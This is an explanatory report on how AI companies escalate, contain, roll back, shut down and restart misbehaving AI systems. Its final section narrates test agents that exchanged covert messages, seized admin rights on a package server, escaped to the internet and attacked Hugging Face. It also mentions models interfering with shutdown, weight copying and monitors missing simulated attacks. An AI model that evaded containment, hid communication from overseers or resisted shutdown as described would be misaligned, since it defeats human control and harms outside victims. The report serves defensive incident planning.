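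A company can do this arithmetic before an incident and base each person's authority on how long it takes to reach the next person in the chain. With these figures, the engineer should already have permission to stop the system if a senior decision at night usually takes more than two hours. The company could instead shorten the wait or give her a cheaper measure. Suppose pausing only the suspect job would end the harm, and a needless pause would cost $10,000. She should then wait no more than about six minutes before pausing it.

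Better evidence also shortens the wait that would justify stopping the whole service. The monitor in the earlier example produced one real alert in 112, so a full stop is worthwhile only if the wait would exceed 11 hours. After the second check, about 8 alerts in 28 were real, and that threshold falls to 15 minutes. A company could therefore let the engineer pause one job on an unchecked alert but allow a wider stop only after the alert passes the second check.

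OpenAI's half-hour rule looks slow by this measure. If the harm and cost are the same, waiting 30 minutes is right only when the alert has less than a one-in-six chance of being real, but OpenAI reserves the rule for likely violations. OpenAI's true costs may be very different. The company also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything. The technical step is quick by comparison. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision.

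The formula simplifies by treating C as a fixed sum, which is reasonable if the main cost is restarting a long job. But a stopped chatbot loses money every hour until someone reviews the stop. If a needless stop costs $200,000 an hour, t appears on both sides and cancels out. At a 5% chance that the stop is needed, waiting is better however long the review takes, because the expected loss is $100,000 an hour from waiting and $190,000 an hour from stopping.

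It also assumes that harm accumulates steadily, but the worst harms may come all at once. An agent that is copying its model's weights to an outside server does little damage until the copy is complete, and after that nobody can undo the damage. If copying takes 20 minutes, a one-hour wait is too long to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest automating the response where a person would be too slow and the threat is well defined.

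Outsiders may suffer most of L, while the company bears all of C. If the company counts only a tenth of the harm, the same alert doesn't justify a stop until the wait reaches 19 hours. A company that wants its engineers to count all of the harm has to tell them so, and must not punish them for stops that turn out to be needless, as 19 in 20 will at these odds.

The formula assumes that the stop works and that the senior person decides correctly when she arrives. If she might get it wrong, waiting for her is worth less.

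### What the companies have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe the versions in that study. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI also draw on documents from 2026.

| Company | Who decides | Who can check the decision | What it has published about incidents |
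|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A promise to develop procedures for pausing training and restricting access; an emergency alert system for staff |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee that can reverse decisions | An outline of its incident response plan; a 30-minute limit on top-priority alerts |
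| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed governance bodies | Very little |
| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts, "where relevant" | Very little |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Internal audit | Very little, though staff can report concerns anonymously |
| xAI | Only vaguely described | The company's own reviews | Detailed steps, all of them optional |

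Anthropic has given unusual powers to a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which runs up to version 3.3 (effective 26 May 2026), the Trust has been able since April to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the Trust must both approve when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what already exists.

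The same policy became weaker on pausing development. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company explained this change at length. Version 3.1 then clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Any company already has that freedom, but with a commitment, staff would know which event obliges someone to use it.

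Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff who notice a problem: an emergency alerting and response system for potentially harmful uses, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the Responsible Scaling Officer received anonymous reports, but staff could take complaints about the officer's conduct to members of the board.

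OpenAI has published more about its chain of decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and leadership decides, though leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee may reverse the decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, added an outline of an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A warning may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an incident, set its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate and contain the incident. The outline names no role with the authority to stop a model. In Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the framework, so an incident there may involve two boards.

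In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence staff should assemble before starting or continuing a major training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and the vetoes cover training runs, not products already in use.

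Roles can also change faster than the documents that list them. The May framework lets the Head of Preparedness propose changes to it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Companies should keep the list of people to call in a document they update as soon as anyone changes jobs.

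### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

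Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. NVIDIA scored highest on escalation procedures among the companies whose results the team discusses, with 75%, largely because it promised regular safety drills. Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 got 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere got 10% or less.

The same companies did much better on decisions about whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% and Meta and Microsoft scoring 75%. So companies have written down who approves a launch, but far less about who acts when something unexpectedly goes wrong.

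Wording affected the scores a great deal. A company that wrote "we may" got less credit than one that wrote "we will", because "we may" is not a commitment that anyone can check. In the clearest example, xAI committed in February 2025 to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but wrote "we may notify" in its August version. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that could review decisions. Its third replaced them with the "appropriate governance function", so an on-call engineer can't tell from it whom to contact. Neither company gave a clear reason for the change.

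Writing "may" instead of "will" has some merit, because nobody knows yet which responses to an AI emergency will work, and a rigid rule could force a company into a bad one. California law also provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer weaker wording. A company could meet both concerns by promising that a named person will decide within an hour and record the reasons, instead of promising a particular outcome.

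The scores are based on companies' published frameworks, so a company with excellent private procedures but a vague framework would score badly, and one that published a detailed plan and ignored it would score well. The team acknowledges these problems and notes that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't show that a company is unusually careless, but it does mean that outsiders have little way of knowing who would act in an incident.

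### What drills test

A drill can show whether the people named in a plan know their roles, which reading the plan cannot show. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to train staff on the most likely and most serious scenarios, and on behaviour nobody has seen before. When the behaviour is new, staff need general severity thresholds, temporary measures to use while they investigate, and someone to escalate to.

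CISA ran its first exercise on AI incidents with private companies under its former director, Jen Easterly. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cyberattack on a system that used AI. They looked for ways to share information and assessed their own response procedures. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.

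That was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through what they would do. It suits questions such as which agency a company should call, but can't show whether the engineer's stop command works or whether she would dare to use it. The scenario also involved an attacker, so it did not test how a company would handle a control incident.

Tests of individual steps in the escalation process have produced more concrete figures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each. The monitors caught 8 attacks every time, never caught 20, and caught the other 12 on only some attempts, so testing each of those 12 once would have shown little about how reliably the monitors catch them. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and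 found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. These tests show that an incident may never reach the on-call engineer, but they did not measure how well she and her superiors would respond if it did.

A fuller drill would page the engineer without warning, make the chief executive unreachable, and time how long it takes to stop a harmless test agent. Someone senior would then press for an early restart, to see whether staff refuse. A few successful drills, like a few clean reruns of a model, prove little. If the chain fails one time in ten, a company that runs four drills a year still has a 66% chance of seeing no failures that year. This is a reason to run frequent small drills as well as a large annual one.

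### The case against formal ladders

Four handovers of 15 minutes each take an hour, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. This is a good reason not to require every handover before the first stop. The delay matters much less where the engineer can stop the job herself and only wider stops and restarts require escalation. The October federal guidance, which calls for executives to be personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, suits a whole training programme better than a connection that someone should cut at 2 a.m.

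Escalation ladders can also leave nobody feeling responsible. The engineer has reported the problem, the commander has briefed the executives, and each assumes that someone else is dealing with it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the process one clear owner, perhaps the security operations centre, the team that monitors a company's systems around the clock. An automatic pause also helps, because the system then stops if nobody responds. OpenAI's September guidelines make senior leaders answerable for incidents in their training runs and count this in their performance reviews. That could work, but it also gives leaders a reason not to call something an incident, so reviews should penalise late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves.

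Commercial pressure is harder to address because it affects the people at the top. Xiyue points out that the company has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong financial and reputational reasons to settle on a convenient explanation. The proposed remedy is to separate diagnosis from decision, with technical experts establishing what happened and accountable officials choosing the response. Inside a company, the safety lead would write the diagnosis and executives could not edit it.

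That protects the record, but it may not change the decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto over managers under political pressure. A veto for the safety lead would be stronger, and OpenAI's guidelines now give one to the head of safety for training runs. But everyone with a veto there works for the same company, so the same deadline may sway them all.

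Some companies' rules also let them take competitors into account. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in the study, the company might have lowered its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. These rules have some justification, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. During an incident, though, they also give executives a defensible reason to keep an AI system running.

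A board committee is the last internal check, and it can reverse only the decisions it hears about. If it learns of a dispute through the chief executive, it will hear the chief executive's version. The safety lead should therefore be able to send an objection straight to the committee, and the company should not restart the AI system until the committee has replied.

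## How a system is restricted, rolled back, shut down and restarted

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues gave an early and fairly full list of the actions a company can take on an AI system, which they called "deployment corrections". They sorted these into limits on who can use the system, how often they can use it, which features they get and what they can use it for, with shutdown as the most drastic option. Companies can combine them. For example, a company might let approved auditors retrain a model while everyone else gets a version without that option.

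The times below are rough estimates for a large online service whose staff have built and tested the controls in advance.

| Action | What staff change | Time to take effect | Cost to dependent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Accounts or network addresses | Seconds to minutes | Total for anyone blocked by mistake, nothing for others |
| Limit rates | Caps on requests, users or applications | Minutes | Heavy users' work slows or stops |
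| Remove tools or features | Web access, memory, retraining by customers | Minutes to hours | Products that need the feature break |
| Bar uses | Terms of use, with checks on customers | Days or longer | Honest customers in that field need another supplier |
| Roll back | The version that answers requests | Minutes to a day | Products adjusted to the newer version may break |
| Halt agents | Running jobs, passwords, network connections | Seconds, or hours if access is poorly recorded | Work stops half-finished |
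| Close a deployment | All access to the model | Minutes to hours | Everything built on the model stops |
| Cut computing power | Electricity or network supply to the machines | Minutes, if staff can reach the controls | Unrelated services on those machines stop too |

### Limits that leave the model running

Blocking users works badly when a company doesn't know who they are. Someone who loses an account can open another, or reach the same model through a different firm's app. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers have more trouble identifying these indirect users, and may need identity checks and data-sharing agreements with the firms in between. Such agreements have to be negotiated before an incident. The company can also admit only users on an approved list, which keeps out attackers it hasn't identified but also most of its honest customers.

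Rate limits suit harm that grows with volume, such as spam. Cutting an account's limit from 10,000 messages an hour to 100 removes 99% of its output, but an attacker with 100 accounts can still send 10,000 an hour. Rate limits are useless when a single answer is enough to cause disaster. For dangerous biological or chemical designs, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filters that check the model's output before it reaches the user.

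Some features are easy to restrict because they are outside the model. In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with its new Bing chatbot at five exchanges after the chatbot became erratic in long conversations. Removing an ability from the model itself takes longer and is less certain to work. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

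An agent that loses one tool may also find another way to do the same thing. If staff take away its web browser, it may still reach the internet through a program that downloads software updates. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit such gaps.

Restoring a feature can take far longer than removing it. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after users complained of historically inaccurate images, and didn't begin restoring the feature until August.

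Barring customers from using a system for a particular purpose, such as running a power station, is slow because the company has to find out what its customers are doing. A customer can describe a product vaguely or change it later. The company could instead offer a model trained for only a few permitted tasks. This relies less on customers telling the truth, but building the model may take weeks.

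### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers, but it has become one of the most useful responses to a bad release. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model far too sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Besides flattering users, the updated version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

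OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained what had happened. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval was particularly weak evidence here, because people often like being flattered.

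| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. OpenAI could change it without replacing the model, so users got some relief during the rollback. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

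Most of the delay came before the rollback, which started about three days after the release was complete. Staff spent the weekend watching early use and feedback. Completing the rollback faster would have saved at most a day. A test for sycophancy, or a rule that let the testers' doubts delay the release, might have prevented the episode.

OpenAI then changed its release rules along those lines. It said problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even when the figures looked good. It also promised to develop tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions before general release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but promised to announce such changes in future. These are sensible repairs, but the evidence for what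 went wrong comes from OpenAI itself, and its account doesn't include an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### When removing the new code made things worse

A rollback can also spread a fault. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and one of its attempted repairs increased the damage. The trading software involved did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in its October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

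Knight's order-routing program broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Engineers added new code to it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was due to start that morning. The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted the shares already traded and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

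In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag made that server run Power Peg, and it sent orders without stopping. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. Staff searched for the cause while the system was still trading, and in one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

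From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not linked that account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Knight ended the episode with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. The SEC fined it $12 million.

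Google's advice to undo a recent release before finding the cause is usually good, because a new fault probably came from a new change, but it depends on the older version being safe on every machine. At Knight it wasn't, and disconnecting the program from the exchanges would have been a better first step. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even stopping all the business it ran through that program would soon have saved more money than it lost.

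The same mistake could easily happen with an AI service, which consists of a model, a system prompt, filters, tools and often a memory of past conversations. Engineers change these separately, so if they restore last month's model but keep this month's tools, they create a combination nobody has tested. They should record which versions worked together and restore them as a set. They should also practise the rollback on one machine, and check that the older version behaves as they remember, before they need to do it everywhere.

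### Halting an agent

O'Brien and colleagues included limits on tools and autonomy in their list, but they wrote mainly about models that people use through a developer's interface. Operators have since had to deal with agents that hold passwords, start other programs and leave things behind on machines. Closing such an agent's window may stop very little of this activity.

In the overnight test from the first section, the on-call engineer would have to do four things:

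1. Close the agent's route to the network. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that any access an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway, which gives her a single place to cut it.
2. Revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems.
3. Stop the agent's own process, along with any programs or other agents it has started.
4. Search for anything that could restart it or continue its work, such as a scheduled task, a copy of the model or a message left for another agent.

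The second step often takes longest, because companies don't always know which credentials an agent has. Saul tells organisations to list them before an incident, including the accounts under which software runs and the tokens that let one service act for another. When several agents share an account, revoking one session may leave other means of access open, according to NHIMG, a trade site about the identities that software uses. Staff may have to revoke the parent account and every key issued from it at the same time. That would also cut off every harmless program that uses the account, so it is much safer to give each agent its own account.

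No single company can always do all four. If a customer runs an agent on a developer's model, the developer can stop the model from answering, but only the customer can revoke the agent's access to the customer's database. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, therefore covers the responsibilities of AI providers and consumers as a separate topic in its incident response framework.

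The agencies also suggest using single-use infrastructure where possible. Staff set up a machine for one job and then discard it, which removes any scheduled task an agent has hidden there. The agencies want companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels and to watch closely for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so none of these controls should depend on the agent's cooperation or be accessible to it.

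Halting an agent leaves work unfinished. An agent that was moving records between two databases may have deleted them from the first without writing them to the second. Engineers can limit the damage by having agents save their progress regularly and by making each change easy to reverse. NHIMG also recommends deciding whether to contain an agent separately from how to keep the service going. For example, a travel firm could stop its booking agent at once and then decide whether its staff should take bookings by phone.

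### Closing a deployment and cutting its power

Early chatbots were easy to withdraw because little depended on them. Microsoft shut down its Tay chatbot after 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic messages, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days in 2022 because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products rely on it. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

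A hypothetical case illustrates when a company should withdraw a model from everyone, even though customers depend on it. Someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to write attacks on a second company's better model, which filters had protected until then. The filters catch some attacks, but the second company can't repair the filters fast enough, and its model gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. Customers whose work affects safety get priority for help in switching to simpler systems or human operators.

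That help has to be arranged beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks and write them into contracts, together with the developer's right to restrict the model. Fallbacks can also become inadequate over time. If a call centre has replaced 90 of its 100 staff with a model, the remaining ten can answer only about a tenth of the calls when the model is switched off. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, keeping AI's role small from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

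Staff can go further and disconnect the power to the machines that run the model. This works even if the software controls have failed, but if the company rents the machines from a cloud provider, the provider's staff would have to do it. It also doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The most drastic action on the 2023 list is decommissioning, which includes deleting the model or destroying the equipment that holds it. That could destroy evidence, so it makes little sense until investigators have what they need, unless the model is likely to escape or be stolen in the meantime.

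### Conditions for restarting

Practices 5 to 7 of the October guidance amount to conditions for restarting a system: staff have kept the evidence, they know how the incident happened, they have closed the route the agent used and tested the repair, and a named person has approved the restart.

As evidence, staff need the exact model version, its instructions and settings, a record of its actions and tool use, and the state of the machines it touched. Single-use infrastructure makes this evidence harder to keep, because discarding a machine also discards the data on it. The records therefore have to be copied off the machine while the agent is working, to a place where the agent can't alter them.

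**Root cause.** An AI incident often has two causes that engineers can investigate separately: the gap that made the action possible, such as an open network route, and the reason the model took that action. Engineers can usually find and close the gap, but they may never fully explain the model's choice. The three agencies title practice 7 "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", so a company could satisfy it without explaining that choice. This standard is practical, but if the model has an unexplained habit of looking for gaps, it may well find another after it is restarted.

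**Stronger containment.** Repairing one hole in the controls is not enough if the agent found it by searching, because it may find others. The agencies advise companies to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before using them. They would allow AI attackers only where actions outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems.

**A named approver** (see the previous section) should authorize the restart. To judge the risks, the approver should see the evidence, the remaining doubts and the plan for stopping the system again. For the most serious cases, O'Brien and colleagues include a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve the model's return.

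A company can then restart the system in stages. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000 and normally has a million conversations a day. If the company reopens it to 1% of traffic, it will have 10,000 conversations on the first day. If the fault remains, it should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is roughly 1 in 22,000. A day with no sign of the fault would therefore be strong evidence that it has been fixed, provided the monitors can recognise it.

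The same day would have only about a 1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. If the repair has failed, the trial also exposes about ten real users to the fault it was meant to fix. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that is rude, but not for an agent that might break into other firms' computers. A company should test such an agent for much longer in an isolated environment, then restart it with fewer tools.

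### Why nobody can recall released weights

Almost every action described so far depends on the company controlling access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run it on their own machines, where the developer can't block an account, add a filter or install an older version.

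Copying is also fast. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, someone can download it in about 19 minutes. Even restricted sharing can fail. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. A takedown request can remove a link, but not the copies people have already saved, and stolen weights are just as hard to recover.

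The developer can still stop offering the model's files, warn users, and ask the main hosting sites to remove the files, which would at least make the model harder for casual users to find. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run it. O'Brien and colleagues think these providers may have unusual leverage over monitoring and shutdown. None of these steps stops someone who has a copy and their own suitable hardware from running the model, so the last reliable chance to prevent harm is before release.

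Open weights protect dependent users from one of the harms in the table above. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer closes a deployment, and can stay on an old version that works well. But the hospital then has to do the developer's job in an incident, so it needs staff who can notice a fault and switch the model off.

### Costly to reverse, or impossible

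Containment might also fail because the AI system is operating beyond anyone's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts such events by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, a distinction it takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

If recovery is possible but extremely costly, authorities need a plan to contain the system, then eliminate the threat, and only then restore what they shut down. If they reconnect everything after containment alone, they face the same threat again, and the system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

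No response plan can help if recovery is impossible. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to spend money in advance to make recovery possible in such scenarios, which the paper calls resilience. Engineers could, for example, build hardware that blocks commands to autonomous machines without a valid cryptographic key, and give people a physical way to quickly shut down energy supplies. The hope is that even a system much cleverer than its makers can't get around physical and mathematical limits.

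The recoverable cases divide again by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against its overseers. In accidental loss of control, nobody intends it. Many agents might interact too fast for people to follow, say, and exhaust a financial market's liquidity. Gruetzemacher matches each type with measures of three strengths:

| Class | Adversarial: escalate step by step | Accidental: automatic circuit-breakers |
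|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used as countermeasures | Automatic stops, isolation, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects accepted | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of linked infrastructure |

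The argument for treating accidental spirals and adversaries differently is that an adversary adapts to each measure, while an accidental spiral should stop once something breaks the links that drive it. Authorities can therefore design circuit-breakers for accidental spirals to reset quickly, like a stock market halt. Escalation against an adversary needs deliberate authorisation, and authorities must keep the measures in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

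This is useful for planning, but harder to apply at the start of an incident, when nobody may know whether a system is hostile. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and suggests that the response should still work if they are poor. That seems too optimistic for the strongest measures, since mistakenly shutting down the power grid could kill many people. The accidental category is also broad enough to include societies that slowly become too dependent on AI to switch it off, and a circuit-breaker that resets quickly would do little to help them.

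Gruetzemacher's second kind of resilience makes shutdowns less harmful, through secure supplies of food and medicine and backup power. If a national shutdown would certainly stop a catastrophe but would itself do a tenth as much harm, it would be worthwhile only when the chance that the threat was real exceeded 10%. If preparations reduced the harm from the shutdown to a hundredth of the catastrophe's, that threshold would fall to 1%, and officials could act much earlier on uncertain evidence.

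## Where escalation failed in 2025 and 2026

These controls help only when someone decides to use them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble three times, the first more than six weeks before the break-in.

Most of what outsiders know about those occasions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced it after six days at OpenAI's offices. It covers what the agents did but not how the company responded, so information about OpenAI's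 decisions comes largely from OpenAI itself.

### A sighting in late May

According to Willison's (2026) timeline, which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company started a training run for an experimental, unreleased model on 7 May. The next day, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the files through an internal server that supplied software packages, but failed and left a file there. On 12 May, a different agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that should have been working separately were exchanging messages through the server. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet.

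Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI gave no reason in its account of the sighting. The team may have taken the behavior for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's researchers deal with reward hacking constantly and patch most cases they find, so a team that sees an agent cheat may file a bug instead of escalating it.

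A research team, at the bottom of the chain, had the information at that point. On the illustrative severity scale above, an agent that reaches an outside computer is at level 3, so an incident commander should have heard within 15 minutes, regardless of whether the agent was cheating or escaping.

Delay did more harm here than it would with an ordinary software fault, because the model was still learning. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the model. Agents also earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, which can make a model more likely to do it again. The agents that set up a new message board in July came from training that overlapped with the first board. By then, repairing the server could not undo the whole problem, and a rollback might have had to go back to a version of the model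 from before the first board existed.

### The alert on 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to learn the models' full ability. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders investigated and concluded, largely correctly, that the activity came from ExploitGym and that the agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

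The alert arrived and the investigation worked, but the grade was wrong, so better monitoring would not have helped that day. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a network scan may have looked like expected behavior. The responders' advice would be easier to understand if they had correctly dismissed fifty similar alerts that month.

The message board was harder to explain away, because agents in separate runs should never exchange messages, however aggressive the test. Two weeks before the break-in, a trigger based on contact between runs would have sent the case from the on-call staff to an incident commander and the safety lead, who could have paused the test while they found out how far the agents had got. It was also the second time in about a month that someone at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board, and a shared register of such sightings would have shown the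 responders the pattern.

### The outage on 4 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity brought the package server down. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the vulnerability. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

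The response handled the cybersecurity incident quickly and carefully, but this was also a control incident, and the remedies dealt with the server more than with the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The on-call staff had confirmed its existence eight days earlier, but that finding had apparently not reached their leaders.

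The takeover of the server should have triggered the highest level of escalation. The server was part of the barrier around the tests, and agents had held administrator rights over it for more than a week. If a company defines an emergency by what its staff can no longer do, losing control of the barrier qualifies. Restarting the tests would then have required the safety lead's written agreement, and she would presumably have asked whether the agents could find another way through the barrier. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the public internet through a different weakness in the same server.

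### The break-in and how OpenAI learned of it

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Over three days, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

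Nobody at OpenAI had this information, so nobody could escalate it. The volume of messages could have triggered an escalation. Within hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined the board and sent a combined total of more than a thousand messages. No person could have read everything that followed, but software can count requests to a server and report a sudden rise.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Many of the agents' runs also terminated on 12 July, but METR could not establish why. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to discover what had happened came six days after the attack ended.

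By then OpenAI had missed another chance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A company that runs hacking tests should respond to such news by searching its own network records for contact with the victim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, already listed the press among its sources of warnings.

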